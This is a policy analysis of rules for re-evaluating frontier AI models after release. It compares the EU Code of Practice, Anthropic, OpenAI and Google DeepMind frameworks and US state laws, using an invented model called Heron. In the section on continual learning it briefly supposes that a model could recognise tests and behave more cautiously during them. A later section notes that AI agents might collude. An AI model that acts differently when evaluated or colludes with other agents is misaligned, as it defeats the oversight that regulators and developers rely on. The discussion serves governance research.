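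"A reasonable amount of time" is equally vague, although the chapter sets deadlines in days for reporting incidents. If Heron 2 contributes to a serious and irreversible disruption of a power grid, its provider has two days to make a first report after learning of the model's involvement. The provider has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. But a company that learns its model has become able to cause such a breach has no fixed number of days to reassess it. The five business days for sending an update to the AI Office begin only after the company's own approval procedure has ended.

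The exception for unchanged models causes a subtler problem, because a fixed date for reassessment is most useful when a model appears not to have changed. Suppose that Heron 2 had received no new tools in March and nobody had published a scaffold. Its capabilities in July would be the same as in January, so the company could skip the six-monthly update. If the institute's June result were public, the exception would not help the company much, because better evidence about the model separately requires an update. But that duty arises only when the company has reasonable grounds to doubt its assessment. If nobody had repeated the puzzles with longer runs, nobody would have found such grounds, and the exception would remove the only date that would have forced a new assessment.

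Other parts of the chapter narrow the gap. The company's light tests may run on a fixed schedule, outside evaluators may find what it missed, and a general improvement in testing methods is a ground for an update even without a new result on Heron 2. Whether these provisions close the gap depends on the trigger points the company chose and how many evaluators it admitted. A small amendment would do more to close it, by applying the exception only if the signatory also confirmed that testing methods had not materially improved since the last report.

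There is still a reasonable case for leaving the terms open. Developers update their models constantly, and many updates fix a bug or change the tone of an answer. Requiring a full assessment for each would occupy scarce testers needed for the dangerous cases. A numerical definition of "material" would also be hard to write, because the amount of computation used to make a change is a poor guide to its effect. Samwald and colleagues state that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk and that signatories need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate.

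A fixed deadline has drawbacks. If good tests take at least 20 business days, a two-week limit would produce bad ones, and Anthropic had already lengthened its own testing interval to avoid rushed work. A single deadline also can't suit every case. Developers should act within days if a public scaffold makes intrusions easy, but they can take the time for careful experiments after a modest rise on a biology benchmark.

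Open terms can also work against a company that tries to exploit them. According to the chapter's preamble, every measure should be read in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks, partly because AI is developing rapidly. A company that relied on the exception for unchanged models while ignoring a well-known advance in testing would have a weak defence. The chapter's lead drafters recommended that the Commission review the text regularly, for instance every two years, and that the AI Office issue guidance in between. The signatories also have a joint taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently.

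These arguments support a flexible standard for materiality better than they support having no outer time limit. In the incident rules, the drafters matched deadlines to severity. A similar scale for reassessments, with a short deadline for a preliminary judgement and a longer one for the full tests, would leave time for careful work. Without one, the AI Office will have to decide case by case what "reasonable" means, and a company can learn that it was too slow only after the delay.

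### Providers that have not signed

The Code is voluntary, unlike the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on re-evaluation. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have found the Code an adequate way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, but by the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

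A provider that doesn't sign the Code must still meet Article 55, which the AI Office can enforce from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Under Article 55(2), such a provider must show the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means of compliance". Once the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard, providers that follow it will be presumed to comply with the duties it covers. These duties rarely apply to firms that only modify someone else's model because, according to the European Commission, such firms become providers only in exceptional cases.

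The six-month date, the five grounds and the duty to finish testing before a deliberate change therefore do not directly bind a provider that has not signed the Code. Such a provider could propose to re-evaluate yearly, or only in response to events, and argue to the Commission that this is adequate. The Commission will probably compare any such plan with the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a minimum standard of practice that may also shape expectations outside Europe. If the AI Office had found the Code inadequate, the Commission could have imposed common rules on all providers. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.AI do not appear on the list of signatories. For any systemic-risk model they offer in the EU, the interval between tests depends on what each company proposes and the Commission accepts.

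## The case for developers setting their own schedule

Many developers would rather decide for themselves when to reassess a released model. They run the tests, know which ones are no longer useful, and can rewrite an internal policy within weeks. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026. The company originally set a fixed testing interval, then lengthened it and later dropped it, and published its reasons each time.

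### The developers' reasons

Tests go out of date quickly. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying in advance which tests it would run. Predefined tests can miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger warrants, according to the changelog in Anthropic's policy, and the company's most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. By 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. Anthropic explained in February of that year that it could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that the tests were too weak to show it was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

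Developers learn little from repeating a saturated test on a fixed date. If Heron answers nearly every question in a virology quiz correctly in January, its score can't rise much in July, even if a new scaffold has made it far more useful in a laboratory.

Fixed dates can also make the tests worse. Under its original three-month interval, Anthropic found that its teams prioritized frequent testing over thorough testing and had too little time to improve their methods. They finished one round three days late, and Anthropic credited the delay with better elicitation. Testers who rush elicitation will usually underestimate the model, so a company could test on schedule and still get falsely reassuring results every time.

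OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its voluntary policy on severe risks, notes that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often and with less training than before. OpenAI therefore relies on automated tests that it can run for each release, and uses occasional deeper studies to check that those tests still measure the right thing.

Anthropic also argues that a report on the whole company is more informative than a test of each model. When it releases a model, it publishes a "system card" describing that model. Its Risk Reports explain how its models' capabilities, the ways people might misuse them and the safeguards in place fit together, and they estimate the overall risk. Suppose Heron and its successor share a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking. A flaw in the filter would make both models more dangerous, but testing either model's hacking skill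 would not reveal it.

The broadest argument comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that a rigid commitment helps only if the people who wrote it predicted the future well. Otherwise, he says, safety staff spend their time satisfying the letter of a rule instead of doing more useful work, and their colleagues come to resent safety rules in general. He wants policies to reduce risk as much as possible for each unit of "business pain".

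Karnofsky also thinks the old policy distorted the company's judgement of its own models. The policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow development if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. He expects staff to find it easier to be honest in a report that describes the risk without triggering a pause or slowdown.

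### Anthropic's testing clock

Anthropic's 2023 policy tied new tests to growth in effective compute, but it also required testing every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools, which a measure of training might miss. In October 2024 the company extended this interval to six months.

Version 2.2 of the policy, in force from May 2025, shows how the longer interval worked. Anthropic first did a preliminary assessment of "new and existing models, as needed", comparing each with the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model counted as "notably more capable", and so needed its own comprehensive assessment, if its results on automated tests in risky fields had improved as much as they would with four times the effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The executive responsible for the policy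 could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time.

According to a footnote, elicitation methods included better prompts and scaffolds. The company measured progress in these methods by calendar time because it had no way to measure their combined effect. This was crude, but it meant that six months of general progress in the field was enough reason to test a model again, and nobody had to prove first that the model had improved.

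Suppose Heron's developer had followed this policy and completed a comprehensive assessment in January. Another would have been due in July and ideally finished within about a month. The testers would have had to account for a realistic attacker's resources, so the scaffold published in July would have been relevant. They might also have tried longer runs and discovered in August what the government institute found in November.

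The policy had a gap, however, because it compared each model with the last one to be thoroughly tested. If the company had thoroughly tested a stronger Heron 2 in April, the original Heron might never again have counted as notably more capable than the last tested model. The policy also did not specify whether the six months ran separately for each model. A company following it could therefore have kept testing its newest model without retesting the old one that customers still used.

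Version 2.2 did require Anthropic to apply the next level of safeguards after a bad result. If it could not do that immediately, it could use interim measures, such as blocking some responses or switching to a weaker model for dangerous subjects. If those were inadequate, it would replace the model with a less capable one until the full safeguards were ready. The company expected this to happen rarely.

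### From tests to Risk Reports

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, removed the fixed schedule for testing models. Anthropic instead promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models. The reports also cover models that only its staff use, if these could pose significantly greater risks than the public ones.

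Anthropic must publish Risk Reports on a schedule, but it does not promise that the evaluations in them will be new. A report published in December could rely on a test from January if the company thought the result still held. For each model in scope, Anthropic must present capability and alignment evaluations, their results and other evidence as appropriate, though it may analyse similar models together. It also promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case that its models are dangerous, for example by evaluating their capabilities. No version of the policy from 3.0 to 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, requires a new test of an unchanged model when elicitation improves.

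The policy also requires Anthropic to publish some analyses between Risk Reports. Under version 3.0, it had to do so when it released a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, or within 30 days of determining that a model used only by its staff was in scope. Since version 3.3, introduced in May, a newly released model needs a separate analysis only if it is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, whether in a Risk Report, a system card or elsewhere. The 30-day limit applies to a model used internally if it could pose much greater risks than the models already analysed, through sabotage or the automation of research.

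These rules work well for new models but less well for old ones. If Anthropic discovered that an internal model was much better at automating research than it had thought, it would have to publish an analysis within 30 days. If it made the same discovery about a model it had already released, or if someone outside the company built a scaffold that greatly improved that model, the policy would not require an analysis before the next Risk Report.

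Version 3.4 can lengthen the wait slightly, because a report now describes the company's models and activities as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. The company made this change so that its staff would not have to add very recent developments at short notice. If it published a report on 1 July with a coverage date of 1 June, a scaffold that appeared on 2 June might go unmentioned until the next report, which could come as late as 1 January, seven months after the scaffold appeared.

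A worrying result also no longer leads automatically to the withdrawal of a model. Each report must explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. If their case depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse.

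### How much flexibility the reasons justify

Anthropic's experience with rushed tests is good evidence against a three-month interval, but weaker evidence against having any interval, since the company's own remedy in 2024 was to allow six months. Anthropic did not mention testing every six months as a problem when it explained the 2026 rewrite. It blamed ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and future safeguards that no company could achieve alone.

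The argument that tests go out of date mainly supports letting developers choose their methods. A rule can set the date for testing and leave the choice of test open, as the EU Code largely does. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy did this too. It required strong evidence about what attackers could achieve but did not specify which tests to use.

Karnofsky's point about distorted judgement is more persuasive, but it concerns the consequences of tests rather than their timing. Staff felt pressure to find their models safe because the alternative was a pause. A company could drop the automatic pause and still promise to test its released models twice a year. Without the pause, it would also have less reason to avoid looking for bad results.

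He accepts that flexibility to do the right thing is also "flexibility to do nothing", and that the policy's wording does not force the reports to be good. He hopes outsiders will compare the reports and put pressure on companies that publish poor ones. He has seen something similar inside Anthropic. After the company published a report on its safeguards in 2025, staff who were considering a change to its filters often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update.

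The same pressure might encourage re-evaluation. Twice a year, Anthropic has to explain in writing why it still believes its evidence about every public model, and it would be embarrassing to cite a test that predates a well-known advance in scaffolds. But readers can only notice this if they know when the company ran each test and with what set-up. The policy does not explicitly require either detail. Requiring both would add little work and would still let the company choose its own schedule.

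Outside opinion of the rewrite is mixed. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, at first disliked it, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but they came to a more favourable view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They prefer an honest policy to promises that a company would not keep, and they point out that no other leading developer explains its deployment decisions in such a structured way. They still worry that competitors will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing comparable reports.

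### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has never relied on fixed schedules to the same extent. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, it assesses a release if the model could plausibly reach a dangerous capability level that existing safeguards do not address. This includes new frontier models and some updates to old ones. OpenAI also counts significant changes in how it offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, publishing its weights or adding major features, if they mean the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

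Heron's March update would probably fall under this framework, but the July scaffold would not, because the developer deployed nothing. The framework still addresses the underlying problem in principle. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolds and other techniques keep improving. It tests with the best scaffolds available at the time, allows for the remaining uncertainty in its assessment, follows new elicitation techniques, and promises to "reassess our evaluations as needed".

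That phrase could mean rerunning the tests on released models, or only improving the tests for the next one. Under either reading, the framework sets no maximum interval. OpenAI recognises more clearly than most developers that a test result can come to understate a model's capabilities, but it decides for itself whether that calls for a new test.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

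OpenAI's new document has a six-month rule only for models subject to the EU AI Act. Under this rule, OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models. The Code instead makes updating the report the default, with broadly the same exceptions.

One exception is looser in OpenAI's version. The Code excuses a company from the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. OpenAI's version requires only that the capabilities have not "materially" changed, and does not mention propensities or affordances. Suppose Heron 2 gained access to a customer's email and files but scored the same on every test. Its affordances would have changed, so the Code's exception would not apply, but OpenAI's might. OpenAI is still bound by the Code as a signatory, so its summary should not reduce what it owes the AI Office, but the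 summary does show how the company may read its commitments.

Between these dates, OpenAI will update a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Its examples are further training, riskier uses or integrations into its own systems, and serious incidents. They do not include better testing methods, which the Code lists, or improvements by outsiders, but both could still count under the general rule. The framework also says that OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think that a model's risks have changed, but it does not promise to do so.

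OpenAI's work on its model Astra is a recent example of a developer continuing to test without a fixed date. OpenAI first judged that Astra might have reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, then gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations. In September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI therefore needed stronger safeguards for the release.

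This supports flexible testing, since the company revised its judgement upwards even though doing so put it at some disadvantage. However, it did so while preparing to release the model. A planned launch gives a developer a deadline, a team of testers and a decision to make. Once a model has been on sale for eight months, there is no such deadline, team or decision, and the developer usually needs the same testers for the next model.

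In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In November it described its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff begin to use them, and protects against misuse once the public has access. It also requires a review before staff use and again before release. Both reviews take place before release, so they do not set a date for testing the model afterwards.

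### Google DeepMind and the terms compared

Google DeepMind also began with fixed intervals. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. By the September 2025 version, it had replaced these intervals with a rule based on changes to the model. It assesses a new frontier model's risks before first releasing it outside the company, and reassesses them if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. It follows this rule until it retires the model or releases a more capable one.

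That last condition matters for outside enhancement because customers may keep using an older model long after its successor appears, and better scaffolds can still improve it. Google DeepMind's testers do give models suitable scaffolds to estimate what people are likely to build with them. But they make this estimate at the time of the test, and the framework has no fixed date for checking it.

The table compares these terms. "Longest interval" means the longest time a company can wait if no event forces it to act earlier.

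| Policy | Trigger | Longest interval | Outside enhancement | Better measurement | Required consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Material change, serious incident, a condition the company listed in advance, or a date | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Covered once the company has reasonable grounds to act | Covered: materially better testing methods are a ground for an update | Full assessment and updated report; more safeguards, restriction or withdrawal if the risk is unacceptable |
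| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Gain equal to fourfold effective compute, or six months of new techniques | Six months, possibly longer for older models | Covered by the six-month rule, which counts scaffolds and prompts | Covered by the six-month rule | Stronger safeguards, interim measures or withdrawal if the company cannot show the model is safely below a threshold |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Date of the next Risk Report, or a significantly more capable new model | Six months between reports; no limit on the age of a test | No separate trigger for public models | No separate trigger for public models | Published analysis of whether benefits justify the risks |
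| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | New or changed deployment that might reach a dangerous level | None set | Allowed for in testing; no trigger after release | Evaluations reassessed "as needed" | Adequate safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Reasonable grounds to doubt that the risks are still acceptable | Six months for a decision on updating, for models under the EU Act | Not listed, but the general rule could cover it | Not listed, but the general rule could cover it | Risk assessment and updated report "as appropriate" |
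| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | New version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | None set | Allowed for in testing; no trigger after release | No explicit trigger | Further risk assessment |

Of the developers' own policies, only Anthropic's 2025 policy clearly required a new test because elicitation had improved, and Anthropic has since replaced it. All the policies cover changes made by the developer reasonably well. They differ most on changes that the developer did not make and may not know about.

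### How state laws enforce a company's own promises

A company can ignore a voluntary schedule. California and New York have tried to fix this weakness by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, without writing a schedule themselves.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must write, publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must review the framework every year and, if they make a material change, publish their reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

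SB 53 counts the computing power used for fine-tuning and other material modifications to an earlier model, which a rule that stopped at the first release would leave out. A developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. A large developer must include a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. But the developer's own framework explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

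Heron would be outside the law, since its 8.08 × 10^24 operations are less than a tenth of the threshold. If Heron had been large enough, the March update might have required a new transparency report, depending on the company's own definition. The July scaffold would not have required one, because the developer had not modified or redeployed anything, and neither would the November result. The law could require a new test in those cases only if the company had promised one in its framework.

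SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Williams and Freund consider the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly consistent with what these summaries require. But the summaries cover a company's own use of its models, so they are not a quarterly check on the models it sells.

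New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to review their safety protocols every year to account for changes in their models' capabilities. It also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Like that law, the amended act relies on developers' published frameworks and treats a substantially modified model much like a new one. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Congress had not passed any of the 2026 frontier AI bills by early December, so no federal law adds a duty to re-evaluate models after release.

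Making promises enforceable also affects which promises companies make. A developer that commits to testing every released model twice a year can now break the law by testing late, while a competitor that promises to test "as needed" can hardly break its promise. Anthropic and OpenAI have both separated their legal commitments from their broader policies. Anthropic meets the state and EU requirements through public documents that include a Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI names its Frontier Governance Framework as the one that California's law requires. This lets the companies keep their more ambitious voluntary policies without making every sentence in them enforceable, so a reader who finds a testing schedule in a company's best-known safety policy can't assume that California could enforce it.

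## The case for regulating systems, computing services and companies as well as models

The duties described so far fall mainly on the company that trained the model. Goemans and colleagues argue that testing by that company will become less effective as more capability comes from outside the base model. They want rules for systems, companies, AI agents and cloud services as well as for models. Nine of the eleven researchers work at Google DeepMind, which could benefit if other firms took on some of the responsibility. But several of their proposals would also add to developers' duties.

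### Three sources of capability outside the base model

Goemans and colleagues sort these "non-model gains" by their source. An inference gain comes from more inference compute. A systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools, elaborate prompts or fine-tuning for a narrow use. An asset gain comes from something the developer and its testers lack, such as classified data on software flaws or a government's knowledge of nuclear physics. The sources often combine. For example, a hacking agent might use a scaffold to recognise flaws and extra inference compute to search thousands of files for them.

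Each source makes testing harder in a different way. Newer models have learned through reinforcement learning to use extra inference compute, so a thorough test now needs large and expensive runs. Scaffolds are hard to test because there are so many possible designs. Most add nothing important, and basic tools help less as models improve, but a complex system of several agents can add more when the underlying model is better. Restricted assets are the hardest to test for. If a government connected Heron to its store of undisclosed software flaws, the developer could not recreate that setup to test it. The developer could design tests with a national security agency, but the results might not apply to any other agency. Fortunately, only a few organisations hold such assets.

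Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, has estimated how inference gains affect rules based on training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests that multiplying inference compute by ten helps about as much as multiplying training compute by about five (10^0.7). By this rule of thumb, a model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27.

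The government institute in the Heron example let each attempt run fifty times as long. Fifty to the power of 0.7 is about 15, so Heron would have performed like a model trained with about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above both the European and the Californian thresholds. This conversion is uncertain, however. In an updated version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025), Ord estimates that ten times more inference compute is worth three to ten times more training compute, and notes that the gains often level off. With that range, Heron's equivalent training compute would be between 5 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^26 operations, still above the European threshold.

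Ord's conclusion also became milder. In the first version he warned that inference scaling threatened to make training-compute thresholds unworkable. By October he thought it complicated them but was not necessarily a reason to drop them, because models with large training runs also benefit from extra inference compute and will probably remain the most capable. Regulators can't easily add inference compute to the count, since the total would then depend on how each customer used the model. Ord suggests they could rely more on capability tests with large inference budgets. Caputo (2025) points out that regulators also lose advance warning. When progress came mostly from larger training runs, they could roughly predict a model's capabilities from the resources that went into it, and prepare.

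The shift may be smaller than it looks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that longer tasks need more computation, just as they take a person more time. If a new model does a week's work for the same fraction of a human's wage as its predecessor cost for a day's work, the model itself has improved. This is a good reason not to credit inference scaling with all the recent progress between generations of models, but it applies less to a model already on the market. Heron's parameters were the same in November as in January, so an improvement in the base model cannot explain its higher score.

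### Models that keep learning, and other future gains

Goemans and colleagues expect three more developments to weaken rules that focus on models. Developers may put models into robots, where an error or a user who tricks the model could cause physical injury. Widespread use may create risks that no test of a single model would reveal. For example, thousands of firms might depend on one model and share its flaws, or trading agents might set off one another's sales in a falling market. Finally, models may learn continually, changing their parameters while people use them.

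Continual learning would cause the most trouble for re-evaluation, because there would be no fixed version to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary programming assistant that learns whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects its suggestions. Over six months it learns about hacking from security researchers who use it for legitimate work. It also learns that people who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, so it refuses less often. Nobody has attacked the assistant or released an update, so a rule that requires testing each new version would never apply.

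More frequent tests would only partly solve the problem, since the model could learn from the tests and behave more cautiously whenever it recognised one. The essay proposes limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state, with automatic re-evaluation if it exceeds that limit. Developers could also log what the model learns, or keep its safety behaviour in a part that does not change. After each batch of updates, they could check whether the internal mechanisms behind the model's refusals still exist, which might reveal damage before its behaviour changes. None of these methods is ready, and a drift limit would also need a good measure of distance, because a small change to the parameters can have a large effect on behaviour.

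### Asking what a particular attacker could do

Finding the most that a model could ever do is becoming too expensive. Developers can partly adapt their tests to all this by asking instead what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time, a shift that Goemans and colleagues describe.

Suppose Heron's testers use a practice network with ten stages, from a first foothold to full control of a power company's switches. An ordinary attempt costs $20, and an attempt fifty times as long costs $1,000. The invented results below show the furthest stage each attacker could reach with Heron's help.

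| Attacker | Resources | January | After the July scaffold | With longer runs as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | $200, two weeks, public software | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Criminal group | $200,000, three months, five experienced hackers | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| State | $20 million, one year, undisclosed software flaws | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The scaffold helps the student most, because the criminals had already built something nearly as good. The longer runs help only the criminals, since the student cannot afford even one. If the developer's limit is that nobody with less than $1 million should get past stage 7, Heron meets it in January and July but not in November.

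The state could take over the network from the start, but the developer cannot measure this because it has never seen the flaws the state would use. A state with such resources might also succeed without Heron, so the developer needs to know how much Heron would help it.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss and the EU Code already take this approach to some extent. It makes testing more manageable, but the results go out of date as prices fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. At that rate, the $1,000 attempt would cost $100 to $200 a year later, and the student could afford one or two attempts.

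Much of that fall comes from newer, smaller models that match older ones, so Heron itself would probably not become cheaper so quickly. The estimate also depends on benchmarks, which tend to overstate the abilities of small models. A developer could still use price as a trigger, testing again once an attacker on its list could afford a kind of attempt that used to be too expensive. Even then, as Goemans and colleagues acknowledge, developers may not anticipate everything that others will do with their models.

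### Firms that build systems on other companies' models

The security firm that published the July scaffold knew what it had built before Heron's developer did. Goemans and colleagues would therefore give such firms some responsibility when their system is significantly more capable than the model inside it, especially in programming, AI research or cybersecurity. The firm would evaluate its system and add safeguards, much as model developers do now, and the model's developer would help by explaining what its own tests had covered. This rule would catch capability gains from new systems before their release, but it would miss gains that come from a customer paying for longer runs.

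The main obstacle is finding the few firms that matter among the many that build language tutors and customer service bots. The trigger is also somewhat circular, because a firm may not know that its system is unusually capable until it has run the tests that the trigger is meant to require. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, add that these firms often have limited access to the underlying model. They may weaken one of its safeguards without noticing, or they may notice but be unable to repair it. If an anonymous programmer posts a scaffold on a forum, there may be no firm to regulate.

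### Companies at the frontier

Regulators could instead write rules for any company above a certain size, whatever models it has, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Their sample text covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

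Proponents of regulating AI companies as well as models compare the companies with banks and drug makers. Once a drug is on the market, the manufacturer's later conduct usually cannot make the pills already sold more dangerous, so regulators can approve each product. A bank's failures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. A released AI model is more like the bank's product, since its risks keep changing with the company's safeguards, security and other models. Two models may also be more dangerous together than apart, for example when a skilled agent with no knowledge of biological weapons is combined with a weaker model that has it.

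Regulating the company also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. Under a model-based rule, lawyers could argue over whether Heron becomes a new model when it is given a browser. Ball and Ramakrishnan would require the company to disclose at regular intervals whether it has found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model or system it is training, storing or deploying, and how it looked for them. Between these disclosures, it might also have to report any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability. Anthropic's Risk Reports are a voluntary version of a similar idea.

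If regulation applied only to models with proven dangerous capabilities, developers would have a reason not to look for them. Using spending as the trigger also weakens that incentive, because a company already covered because of its budget gains less by avoiding the test. Ord sees some support for this approach in developers' use of inference compute during training, which may let them build much stronger models internally without outsiders knowing.

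A company-based rule would catch Heron's March update and, if the developer looked for it, the November result. It would catch the July scaffold only after the developer had learned of it, because a small security firm spends far less than $1 billion. The rule would also need to set a minimum amount of testing. Otherwise a company that had hardly tested its model could truthfully report that it had discovered nothing.

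Companies might try to evade the threshold by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators already have ways to treat firms under common control as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice in such a small industry. They have a weaker answer to the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to models well behind the frontier. If that happens, they think company-based rules would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they admit they have no very good solution for the remaining risk.

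### Agents that act and work together

An AI agent can take actions, such as sending emails or buying goods, without a person approving each one. Rules for agents would cover what people may delegate to them and how they deal with one another. Goemans and colleagues suggest limits on what an agent can access, unique identifiers that show which agent did what, and shared protocols for communication between agents. They do not assign these duties to a single party, but the natural candidates are the firm that deploys the agent and the online services the agent uses. A new permission or a new connection to other agents would be a sensible trigger for these duties.

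Such rules could catch systems gains that come from many agents working together, as well as some risks of widespread use. Agents that behave well alone might collude, compete destructively or misunderstand one another in a group. It will be hard to write a precise duty until researchers have better tests for groups of agents. Identifiers would also do little against a criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own machines and omits the identifiers.

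### Cloud services

People who use a great deal of inference compute often rent it, so a cloud company may notice a capability gain from that compute that the developer misses. The cloud company's view is especially useful for open-weight models, whose developers usually cannot see how others run them. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues argue that the law should require computing providers to secure their infrastructure and act as intermediaries for regulators, including by keeping records. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim draw on the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities.

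Goemans and colleagues consider three ways a cloud company could check its customers. It could verify their identities, scan some of their activity for signs of misuse, or look for unusual patterns of computing. They think these checks are most promising in combination. For example, if an automated filter flagged possible work on a pathogen and the customer's inference compute also jumped, the company might inspect selected records, unless the customer was verified and the activity fitted its known business.

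Cloud monitoring has serious practical problems. Searching for software flaws may not require enough computing to stand out from ordinary heavy use. Inference scaling makes monitoring more attractive, but Ord expects it to also make customer checks less effective, because inference, unlike a large training run, is easy to spread over many data centres and smaller providers.

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) argues that the limits the US Constitution places on monitoring depend on what the company has to reveal. A requirement to report objective figures, such as how much computing power a customer used and for how long, would probably be lawful. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their data so that the cloud company cannot read it. Forcing access to that data could amount to an unreasonable search, and forcing the companies to build a way around their own encryption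 would probably violate their freedom of speech. Lu acknowledges that the figures that are easiest to obtain lawfully are often less informative about danger.

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking. The rule covered training runs, so it would not have detected gains from letting a finished model like Heron work longer on a task. Monitoring for those gains would have to go beyond what the rule proposed. President Trump revoked the main executive order behind these reporting requirements in January 2025.

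### Whether to act now

Critics could reasonably call much of this premature. Regulators have limited staff, and several half-developed schemes might work less well than one good set of rules for models, especially if the base model still sets the limit on what scaffolds can do. Goemans and colleagues concede that some of the obstacles may be insurmountable, but argue that governments should prepare now because waiting until model-level rules have clearly failed would be risky. That argument supports research and pilot schemes better than it supports immediate mandates. Williams and colleagues suggest a gradual approach for firms that modify models, beginning with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developer. Regulators would then monitor whether modified models cause harm before imposing duties on a small group of the modifying firms.

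The burden would vary greatly between the measures. Testing duties for every firm that builds on a model could drive out start-ups and require more qualified testers than there are. Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid this by setting a high spending threshold, and regular disclosure costs less than a licence. California's law already takes a company's revenue into account. Company-based disclosure is therefore the closest of these ideas to being practical, but Goemans and colleagues warn that it could become box-ticking, and that licensing could protect established companies from competition.

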